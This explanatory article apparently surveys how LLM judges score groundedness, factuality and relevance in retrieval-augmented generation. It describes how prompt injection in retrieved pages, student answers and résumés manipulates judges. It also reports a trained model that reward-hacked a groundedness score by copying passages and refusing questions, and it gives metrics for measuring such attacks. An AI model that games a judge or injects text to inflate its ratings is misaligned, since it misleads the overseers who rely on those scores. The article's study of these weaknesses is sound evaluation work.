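# Can small text edits manipulate LLM judges' ratings of groundedness, factuality and relevance?

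## What does an LLM judge rate in a retrieval-based answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a document collection. As *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes, a program usually turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the model's prompt. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) points out two weaknesses that RAG compensates for. Language models have no information about events after their training, and they recall rare facts poorly. However, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) observes that models given the right passages still add details missing from the passages or contradict the passages.

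Checking every answer against its retrieved passages by hand is slow, so developers leave much of the work to an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or approve a text. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice broadly, to include scores, labels, choices and written verdicts. They also warn that people can manipulate a text to inflate its score without improving its content. What the judge is rating determines how small an edit can do this and which scores it changes.

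### One answer, five ratings

Suppose someone asks, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower, and when did it open?" The search returns two passages. One, from a 2019 guidebook, reads, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 324 metres tall." The other reads, "Tokyo Tower, completed in 1958, is 333 metres tall." Given these passages, the model answers, "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall. It opened in 1889. Gustave Eiffel's company built it." The guidebook's height is out of date because a new antenna raised the tower to 330 metres in 2022. Last year, a person wrote the reference answer "330 metres; 1889".

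| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it true today? | Does it agree with the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is 324 metres tall | Yes | No | No |
| It opened in 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | No | Yes | The reference is silent |

Groundedness is whether the supplied passages support the answer's claims; much of the literature calls it faithfulness or factual consistency. In this example, two of the three claims are grounded, and the claim about the builder is not. Factuality is whether the claims are true of the world, whatever the passages contain. Two of the three claims pass this test as well, but the one that fails is the claim about the height. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, makes the same distinction, noting that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect passage.

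Correctness means agreement with a given reference answer. This answer gets the height wrong and so fails, or earns half marks under a lenient rule. Had the reference dated from 2019 as well, the answer would have been correct and still false. (Some evaluations replace the reference with a list of "nuggets", key facts that a good report should contain.)

The remaining two ratings concern relevance, which is whether a text addresses the question. The guidebook passage is relevant despite its error, and the Tokyo passage is not. The answer is highly relevant because it addresses both halves of the question and adds only one unrequested detail.

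People can keep these ratings separate if they have clear instructions. Rehman and colleagues told their human annotators to judge support from the displayed passages, without outside knowledge, and to rate relevance separately from truth and support. A language model gets similar instructions in its prompt, but it cannot set aside its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) the way a person can decline to look something up. A judge may therefore rate the claim about Eiffel's company as supported because it is true.

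### How a verdict comes out of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The result is the next-token probability, which Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, define as the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. For a judge, "all the tokens before it" covers the instructions, the question, the passages and the answer under review, in one sequence. The judge has no separate channel for the material it is supposed to assess, so a change anywhere in the sequence, including the parts that outsiders wrote, can alter the logits of the verdict.

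The simplest verdict is a single word. Gu and colleagues reproduce a typical prompt, which asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an article supports a sentence. A program can take whichever word the model writes, or convert the logits of the two words into a number between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 1.6, the probability of "Yes", counting only those two words, is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. An edit that shifts the difference between the logits by 0.5 towards "No" lowers the probability to about 0.475 and changes the written verdict to "No". If "Yes" had led by 5, the same shift would not change the verdict.

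Many judges give a grade instead, often from 1 to 5. Suppose the next-token probabilities for the five digits are 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The most likely digit is 4, and a program that reads only the model's text will record a 4. The alternative is a mean of the digits, weighted by their probabilities:

(1 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.08) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.45) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.63

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) popularized this weighted mean in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that judges tend to give nearly everything the same digit, such as 3, and that whole-number grades produce many ties. Some probability goes to tokens that are not digits, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each digit's probability by the total for all five digits before taking the mean.

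The choice between the most likely digit and the mean affects how large a small edit's effect appears. If an edit moves 0.09 of probability from 4 to 3 in the example, the most likely digit drops a whole grade, from 4 to 3, while the mean drops only from 3.63 to 3.54. In other cases, the mean changes but the most likely digit stays the same. Two studies of the same judge could therefore report a large effect or none, depending on which score they use.

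The mean usually matches human opinion better than the most likely digit does. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each response separately, without writing an explanation first, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, which occurred in 35% of pairs when the small model's most likely digit was used. These results concern general preferences, not groundedness. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference on consistency with a source article, the closest thing to groundedness in their main summarization test. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation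 with human ratings of 0.507 with the weighted mean and 0.501 without it.

Some providers do not release token probabilities, so the evaluator has to run the judge repeatedly and count the grades. Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4 twenty times per text for this reason. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does the same with a judge that compares a response with a reference on a scale from 0 to 4. Twenty samples give a coarse estimate, because changing one grade moves the mean by at least 0.05.

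Written reasoning also matters, because an explanation given before the grade joins the sequence and concentrates the probabilities around one digit. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The mean therefore adds little information to the single digit when the judge explains itself first.

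A program must also extract the verdict from the judge's text. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same, and a program that searches for only one of them will misread the other. Gu and colleagues list this as a source of silent errors. Developers can restrict the judge to a fixed output format, but they also note that this may distort the model's probabilities and lower the quality of its output.

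### Ratings built from several verdicts

A single grade for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. Ragas, the open-source toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds its ratings from smaller steps, and its formulas are now commonly used in RAG evaluation.

For groundedness, a language model first splits the answer into short statements. This is claim decomposition. The model then gets the passages and the list of statements and returns a yes or no for each. The score is

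groundedness = supported claims / all claims

which for the Eiffel Tower answer is 2/3, or 0.67. Every claim has equal weight, a wrong height counting for as much as a stray remark about the builder. The score also depends on how the model cuts the answer up. If it merges the height and the opening date into one statement, the same answer gets 1/2.

Implementations differ in how they show the passages to the judge. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts Ragas to text, images, audio and video, checks each statement against one document at a time because they would not all fit in the model's input. If a claim combines facts from two documents, the judge may then find that neither supports it.

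Answer relevance works backwards. The model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model converts these and the original question q into lists of numbers, and a program compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The score is the mean over the n generated questions:

answer relevance = [sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)] / n

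Suppose the model generates three questions from the Eiffel Tower answer. Two are close to the original question, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.90, and the third, which asks who built the tower, has a similarity of 0.78. The mean is 0.87. This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true, so "The Eiffel Tower is five metres tall and opened in 1750" would produce much the same questions and score. An honest refusal such as "I don't know" does worse, scoring zero in the version that Rehman and colleagues wrote for the programming language R.

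There is more than one formula for passage relevance. In the 2023 version, the model copies out the sentences that help to answer the question, and the score is their share of all the sentences retrieved. The Eiffel Tower search scores 0.5 because one of its two sentences is useful. Rehman and colleagues instead have the judge mark each passage as useful or not, and give a higher score when the useful ones are near the top. The same search then scores 1.0 if the guidebook comes first and 0.5 if Tokyo Tower does. Irrelevant passages after the last useful one do not lower this score.

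Two studies have compared such ratings with human judgement. Es and colleagues reported that Ragas, running on GPT-3.5, picked the same answer as their annotators in 95% of groundedness comparisons. This test was easy, however, because it compared answers that ChatGPT wrote from a Wikipedia page with answers it wrote without the page. In a more thorough check in 2026, Rehman and colleagues had two people and a GPT-4o mini judge assess the same 383 statements from answers about three documents. The judge agreed with the people on 90% to 93% of the statements, depending on the document.

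This raw agreement doesn't show that the judge can find unsupported statements, which is its purpose. Nearly all the statements were supported, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the annotators about as often. Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for what two raters would reach by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 between the two annotators, but was 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 between the judge and the annotators. The judge did flag some statements, but seldom the ones the annotators flagged. Rehman and colleagues regard low kappa as the expected result of such lopsided data, and with so few unsupported statements the figures are certainly unstable. Even so, the study gives little reason to trust this judge to catch a particular false step.

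### Kinds of evaluator

The easiest evaluator to set up is a general-purpose model with a prompt. According to Tamber and colleagues, FACTS Grounding, a public ranking of how well models stick to a source document, used three such models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), while the software company Galileo used only GPT-4o for its own index. Gu and colleagues stress that these ratings can be hard to reproduce, because a provider may change the model without changing its name, and the ratings then change too.

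A small trained consistency model has a narrower task. It takes a source and a text and returns a score for how consistent the text is with the source, usually with no explanation. Much of the early work borrowed from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best-known example in RAG is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. HHEM gives a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. One open version has 110 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the larger Llama models that people use as prompted judges.

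Claim decomposition works with either type of model, as it also does in FActScore, an earlier metric for long answers. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara, adds annotated examples. Before the judge rates a summary, it is given other models' summaries of the same article with the errors that human readers marked, which show where models tend to make mistakes on that article.

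Tamber and colleagues compared these approaches on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, and on three older datasets. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good summaries passed, so guessing yields 50%.

| Evaluator | What it checks at a time | FaithBench (%) | Average of four datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
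| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Single claims | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained model with 7 billion parameters | Whole summary | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Single claims | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding prompt | Whole summary | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o, Ragas prompt | Single claims | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini at high reasoning effort, FACTS Grounding prompt | Whole summary | 68.8 | 75.0 |
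| o3-mini at high reasoning effort, FaithJudge | Whole summary, with nine annotated examples | 84.0 | – |

Scores in the FaithBench column are lower than they would be in everyday use, because FaithBench uses articles chosen for disagreement among existing detectors, including HHEM. Decomposition helped HHEM a great deal on FaithBench but did not help GPT-4o, which on average did better with whole summaries. The prompts also differ, so the table cannot establish whether splitting an answer into claims is worthwhile with a strong model.

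FaithJudge's lead is large, but its size depends on how borderline summaries are counted. The 84.0% figure excludes them. When Tamber and colleagues included them and treated them all as bad, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and the plain prompt 65.2%. The gap was smaller still on a question-answering dataset, where FaithJudge scored 85.4% and the plain prompt 81.6%.

In the test where it scored 84.0%, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 clearly bad summaries and passed the other 74, though nobody was trying to deceive it. It also passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose only fault was "benign", the annotators' word for information that world knowledge supports but the article does not contain. The detail about Gustave Eiffel's company would count as benign. A judge that relies on parametric knowledge would make this mistake, but the human annotators often disagreed about benign cases, so some of these errors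 may come from the labels.

The method requires people to annotate several responses to the same source first. This works for a ranking with a fixed set of articles, but a live system that answers a new question from new passages has no such annotated examples and must use one of the other evaluators.

All of these were in use in 2025 and 2026. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that Vectara's original ranking, which runs on HHEM, had covered more than 160 models by late 2025. Vectara rebuilt the ranking around that time with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. It kept a commercial version of HHEM as the evaluator and ran FaithJudge as a separate ranking. Lucas and colleagues list Ragas, DeepEval, TruLens and ARES, which trains small judges for a particular RAG task, among the tools available to developers in 2026. Such lists don't show how many people use each tool.

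*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular specialised detectors on RAG datasets, including a new dataset with unusually long passages. A basic LLM judge was competitive with the detectors, but all of them scored well below the maximum.

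## Why is this kind of evaluation exposed to tampering?

The accuracy figures so far come from texts that nobody had altered to influence the judge. In practice, several people write parts of the judge's prompt, and some of them have a stake in the score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, divides what a judge reads into the samples under evaluation and the context for evaluating them, such as instructions and examples. RAG blurs this division because the retrieved passages are evidence when the judge rates groundedness but are under evaluation when it rates relevance.

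| Field | Who can write to it | What they could gain | What they know of the judge | How it can go wrong without intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The team that runs the evaluation | A better score, if the team also built the system | Everything | A well-meant rewording shifts the verdicts |
| Question | Users, or the author of a test | Usually nothing | Users know little, test authors more | A user pastes in text that contains instructions |
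| Passages | Anyone whose documents the system searches | Visibility, sales, approval | Usually nothing | A page contains commands meant for other readers |
| Answer | The system's developer, a student or contestant, a model in training | A higher rank, grade or reward | Anything from the full prompt to a single number | Training favours whatever scores well |
| Reference answer | The author of a test | Usually nothing | Often a good deal | The reference is wrong or out of date |

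### Who writes what

Outsiders can't normally edit a judge's instructions, so the main worry there is a developer who both builds a system and chooses how to score it. But honest rewording can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, the written criteria a judge applies, using Qwen3-14B to pick the better of two responses. They searched for rewordings that kept the judge's accuracy on a benchmark but lowered it on a different set of responses, where it fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The language model that rewrote the rubrics wasn't told to harm them. The researchers showed it correct verdicts labelled as errors, and it revised the rubrics to fix these supposed errors. A rubric can therefore pass its usual check and still make the judge less accurate on other responses. Because the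 search was deliberate, the study doesn't show how often ordinary editing produces such a rubric, and it didn't test ratings of groundedness.

Few people gain from tampering with the question or the reference answer, though either can mislead a judge by accident.

The passages are different, because a system that searches the web takes in text written by strangers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a Google study of an archive that gains 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. Google found pages containing text aimed at AI readers. Some of it was harmless, such as a request to "tweet like a bird", but some was malicious, and the malicious kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The people who write such text seem to need little knowledge of the model that will read it, since *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026)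 traces most of the examples it collected to a fairly small set of reused templates.

Most of these pages target AI agents and summarizers. In the case closest to an LLM judge, security researchers at Unit 42 reported their first sighting of web text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

Of the text a judge reads, the answer is the easiest part for people with something to gain to change. A developer may be able to run the judge as often as they like before submitting anything. A student has much less access, and in *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested how often a student could raise a grade without knowing the grader's model, prompt or rubric. They took 100 real student responses to each of 30 questions, added text designed to raise the grade, and had five models mark the results. The grade rose in 56.9% of attempts on average.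 Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Two of the three kinds of added text raised its grades in under 10% of attempts, but invented examples of generous marking still worked on it. The measure counts any rise, however small, and the grades followed a rubric for each question, so these figures don't carry over to groundedness.

Job applicants are in a similar position because each controls a whole document, which *ResumeShield* (2026) points out makes résumé screening an unusually clean case of the problem. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined about 200,000 real résumés and found hidden text aimed at the screening model in roughly 1% of them. More than 90% of these insertions contained no explicit instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss most of them. Tampering is also hard to distinguish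 from ordinary self-promotion. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding promotional text with no new qualifications reliably improved applicants' rankings when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them did it.

Tampering can be unintentional. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that instructions inside a graded text may be inadvertent. A model can also learn to tamper without intent, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high reward.

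Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that a checking model found supported by the passages. On a set of open questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but matches with the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of its text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%.

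The arithmetic explains why. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to count as supported. In one collection of RAG answers, human annotators found 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves unsupported, against 1.9% of the copied ones. If those rates hold, the score of an answer is

groundedness = 0.878 + 0.103 × (share of sentences copied)

so a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 70% raises its score from about 0.92 to 0.95, and the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before. When Pham and colleagues added a penalty for copying, the model found another way to score well: it declined 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1% before training.

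### Why the judge is hard to protect

A judge reads its whole prompt as one sequence, so only punctuation or labels separate its instructions from untrusted text. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on language models, includes the prompt for its own judge, which must answer YES or NO on whether a response completes a task. The task and the response each appear between quotation marks. Those marks are ordinary tokens that a response can also contain, and nothing in the input forces the model to treat the quoted text only as material to assess. If the model follows instructions in that text instead, the result is prompt injection. According to *ResumeShield*, OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications.

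Li and colleagues measured attention in one of their graders, Qwen3-4B. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input as it produces the next token. An added instruction received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell. This fits the pattern in the grades, although attention is only a rough guide to what decides a verdict.

Judge prompts are also often public. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the documentation for a groundedness metric, explains that users can replace the default prompts, which ship with the open-source package. Developers score their own systems with the same published prompts, so anyone can run a copy of the judge and test edits on it in private. Keeping the prompt secret would help somewhat. In the grading study, text that an attacking model had refined over several rounds worked less well than simple handwritten instructions.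 Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because a grade alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. But the handwritten instructions needed no feedback, so a secret prompt would not have stopped them.

Another weakness of groundedness ratings is that they usually involve no reference answer. DeepEval, for example, labels its metric "referenceless". This suits live systems, which have no reference answers for new user questions. But it leaves the passages as the only standard, so whoever writes them controls what counts as grounded. If an answer repeats a false claim from a tampered page, a judge that rates it as grounded is correct.

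An easier way to get a high score is to add supported claims, because the score is an average. The Eiffel Tower answer from the previous section scores 2/3, or 0.67, because one of its three claims has no support. Suppose the answer also mentions that Tokyo Tower is 333 metres tall and dates from 1958. Both claims are in the passages, so the score rises to 4/5, or 0.80, even though the unsupported claim is still there. The answer would now pass with a pass mark of 0.7, which DeepEval uses in its example code, whereas it failed before.

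Factuality ratings reward the same behaviour. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined metrics that split an answer into claims and check each against outside evidence, such as web search results. These metrics give credit for a supported claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed the irrelevant claims, the share of claims that passed dropped by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. One of the training methods they reproduced uses a reward with several terms, the first of which is

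S / (1 + T)

where S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. Its inventors added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. It has a side effect. On this term, an answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 earns 4/6, or 0.67, and one with 16 out of 20 earns 16/21, or 0.76, although the same proportion is supported in each. The full reward adds a bonus for detail, which the released settings switch off, and a language model's rating of the answer's relevance. The first term still counts supported claims that have nothing to do with the question, and Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36% of the biographies from a model trained this way. A relevance rating discourages padding only if the padding costs more in relevance than it earns in support.

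### When the definition is the opening

Two popular tools define groundedness differently. In Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the toolkit's current documentation, a claim counts if the judge can infer it from the passages. In DeepEval's, a claim counts if it does not contradict them. The difference sounds slight, but the claim that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower fails the first test, since neither passage mentions a builder, and passes the second, since neither passage denies it. The same answer gets 0.67 from one tool and 1.0 from the other. (DeepEval's page also tells users, in its list of common questions, that a true claim missing from the passages counts as unfaithful. That doesn't follow from the rule it gives.)

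*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and judged them through DeepEval. As a control, the model also answered without any passages.

| Condition | Groundedness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
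| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The answers generated without any passages got the highest groundedness score, by a gap well outside the margin of error. Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the definition, because without passages there was nothing for a claim to contradict. Refusals may also have contributed. They prompted the model to report insufficient evidence when the documents fell short, and a refusal contains few claims that could fail. Either way, if a company's search index broke and returned nothing, a dashboard that tracked only this score would show an improvement.

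In this case, the low answer relevance score revealed the problem. The problem would have been unlikely under the Ragas definition, because a judge can infer almost nothing from an empty context. A team that compares groundedness scores from two tools, or sets a pass mark without checking which definition applies, has a vulnerable evaluation even if nobody edits the text.

### What a tampered passage has to survive

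A student's essay goes straight into the judge's prompt, but a tampered web page has to get through retrieval first. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system cuts documents into chunks before the embedding search. After the search, it packs the chunks it found into a limited space, where ordering and truncation affect what remains. Bal and Puhan, for example, used chunks of up to 512 tokens and passed ten of them to the model. If someone adds a sentence to the end of a long page, it may land in a different chunk from the paragraph that answers the question, and the system may fetch only the unedited chunk.

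Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured how many edits reach the generator, the model that produces the final answer. Earlier studies had assumed that the system would retrieve the edited document. The experiment used product search on Amazon data, where the attacker wants a product to be recommended. A retriever found ten products, a second model (the reranker) reordered them, and the generator received the first five and recommended three. Yin and colleagues edited the product in tenth place, rebuilt the search index and reran the whole system, using seven attack methods and two kinds of retriever.

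| Kind of edit | Still retrieved | Recommended, if retrieval is assumed | Recommended, through the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Text that a language model wrote and refined (three methods) | 88% to 95% | 50% to 57% | 40% to 54% |
| Token strings found by a mathematical search (three methods) | 71% to 77% | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |

About a fifth of the edited documents dropped out at retrieval. Those edited with the fixed instruction dropped out most often, because the added words diluted the document's match with the query. In a separate test, the reranker moved edited products up the list, which made the attacks more successful, but the cutoff after the first five removed some of them. One method did better in the full pipeline than when retrieval was assumed, because its text repeated the user's query, much as keyword stuffing does, and the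 retriever scored it higher for the overlap.

So retrieval filters imperfectly, and it is least effective against fluent text on the right topic. The exact rates may not transfer to other setups, because Yin and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator, and their product descriptions were short enough that they didn't need to split them into chunks.

The target was also a model that recommends products rather than a judge. A groundedness judge normally gets the same passages as the generator, so the more useful number is how often an edited document was among the five given to the generator. That happened 29% of the time on average across the seven methods, compared with 39% when retrieval was assumed. These products started in tenth place, so they had to move up to reach the top five. An edit to a page that already ranks first only has to keep it in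 the top five, which should be easier, but Yin and colleagues tested only products that started in sixth or tenth place.

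## How is a judge's vulnerability measured?

One way to measure a judge's vulnerability is to make a small edit to a text and check whether the judge's rating changes. A changed rating isn't always an error, because even a small edit can change the rating the text deserves. *Unveiling the Achilles’ Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-word example. In a conversation about a film, someone says, "That's my favorite movie." Changing "movie" to "dish" leaves the reply as positive as before, so a sentiment classifier should give the same result. But the reply no longer fits the conversation, so a relevance judge should give it a lower rating.

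Researchers took many early attack methods from sentiment analysis and similar tasks, where changing a few words usually doesn't change the correct label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used one such method, TextFooler, to look for good texts that automatic evaluators would underrate. People checked a sample of these supposedly good texts and judged 65% of them to be bad. In a conversation about a fish dish, for example, TextFooler had changed "a most popular dish" to "a most popular flat". An evaluator is right to give this a low score, but if the edit is assumed not to affect the correct score, the low score counts as a successful attack.

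The AdvEval method has a strong language model rewrite a text repeatedly. The same model rates each version eight times on a 100-point scale, and the average is used in place of a human rating. AdvEval keeps the versions where this average differs most from the rating given by the evaluator under attack. In dialogue tests on evaluators from 2024 and earlier, it succeeded in 84.8% of attempts to get a good reply underrated and 92.5% of attempts to get a bad one overrated. However, the model's ratings of AdvEval's texts agreed with human annotators only 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the task, so about a quarter of the labels behind these success rates may be wrong.

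### Two tests with opposite right answers

A sound test starts by determining whether an edit changes the correct rating. If the judge's rating changes after a label-preserving edit, which leaves the correct rating the same, the judge has reacted to something irrelevant. The judge has missed something relevant if its rating stays the same after a label-changing edit, which alters the correct rating.

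The same edit can preserve the label for one rating and change it for another. In the Eiffel Tower example, the answer gives the height as 324 metres, which matches the old guidebook but not the true height or the reference answer, both of which are 330 metres.

| Edit | Groundedness | Factuality | Correctness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer, "324 metres" becomes "330 metres" | Should fall | Should rise | Should rise | Same |
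| In the guidebook passage, "324 metres" becomes "330 metres" | Should fall | Same | Same | Same |
| In the answer, the sentence about the builder disappears | Should rise | Should fall | Same | Should rise slightly |
| In the answer, "It opened in 1889" becomes "It opened its doors in 1889" | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Only the last edit is harmless for all four ratings. (Factuality falls in the third row because the deleted claim was true, which leaves one true claim out of two instead of two out of three.)

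Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two tests into two numbers:

S = share of label-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of label-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R means much alone. A judge that approves everything scores S = 1 and R = 0, so it would pass every test of irrelevant edits. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give each judge 0.5, although neither can tell a good text from a bad one, so Chen, Chen and colleagues do not combine the scores.

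They measured S and R for seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a question close to groundedness. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cutoffs so that they could compare judges at a similar level of stability. The judges ignored nearly all the irrelevant edits (S = 0.945), but also about two thirds of the edits that changed the correct verdict (R = 0.319).

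*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026), a tool for auditing judges, found a similar gap when judges marked answers to school maths problems as right or wrong. The small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after fewer than 4% of harmless edits but detected only about 10% of damaging ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked at least 98% of the original answers correctly, and it detected 49% of the damaging edits when one language model wrote them and 68% when another did. The detection rate thus depends partly on how obvious the damage is. Across all judges and tasks, changing the model that wrote the edits shifted the detection rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and the rate of wrong reactions to harmless edits by 0.5 points.

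### Turning changes into numbers

Suppose a judge gives four answers a 3 out of 5, which is the correct grade for each. After a harmless edit to all four, the grades are 5, 1, 3 and 3. Three common measures give very different pictures of this result. The first is the mean score shift:

mean score shift = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) / n

where sᵢ is the score of item i before the edit, s′ᵢ is its score afterwards and n is the number of items. Here the shift is (2 − 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0. The measure is useful for asking whether an edit inflates scores overall, but gains and losses cancel out.

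The verdict flip rate counts changes in either direction:

verdict flip rate = items whose verdict changed / n

If each grade counts as a verdict, the rate is 2/4, or 50%. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cautions that a flip rate measures stability, not correctness, since a judge can flip from a wrong verdict to a right one. The number of flips in each direction is therefore worth reporting.

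On a graded scale, the mean absolute error records how far the edited scores are from the correct ones:

mean absolute error = Σ |s′ᵢ − tᵢ| / n

where tᵢ is the correct grade. In the example it is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, so the judge is off by one grade on average.

Flip rates don't include cases where an edit shifts a judge's probability without changing its verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models chose the better of two responses, and the researchers added irrelevant cues such as an emotional tone or a fake citation. For four kinds of cue, a typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. The verdict flipped about as often. Both kinds of change would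 affect a developer who uses the probability as a score or a training reward.

For attacks that try to get bad answers approved, the usual measure is the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = bad inputs approved / all bad inputs

Some researchers calculate the false positive rate (FPR) using only the bad inputs that the judge rejected before the attack, rather than all bad inputs. Suppose a judge already approves 10 of 100 wrong answers, and an added string wins approval for 18 of the other 90 while the original 10 stay approved. The FPR across all 100 answers is 28%, which is the rate a user of the judge would experience. Across the 90 previously rejected answers it is 20%, which isolates the effect of the string.

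An attacker may have many strings to try. The ensemble FPR is the share of bad inputs that the judge approves under at least one string in a set. Take ten strings, each of which flips a different 8 of 100 rejected answers. Each string has an FPR of 8%, but the ensemble FPR is 80%. If all ten flipped the same 8 answers, the ensemble FPR would be 8%, and if their effects were independent, it would be

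1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ = 0.57, or 57%.

The per-string figure describes an attacker who has to pick one string in advance, while the ensemble figure describes one who can try every string on each answer and learn which one worked. The ensemble figure can only rise as strings are added, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many were used. In one test in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the ensemble figure was 32.7% for the best single string, 71% for the best 70 and 99.85% for all 936.

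### Ruling out other explanations

Every measure needs the judge's ratings of the unedited texts, but a single before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because many judges disagree with themselves. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave judges identical inputs ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. For each item he calculated

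repeat flip rate = pairs of runs that disagree / all pairs of runs

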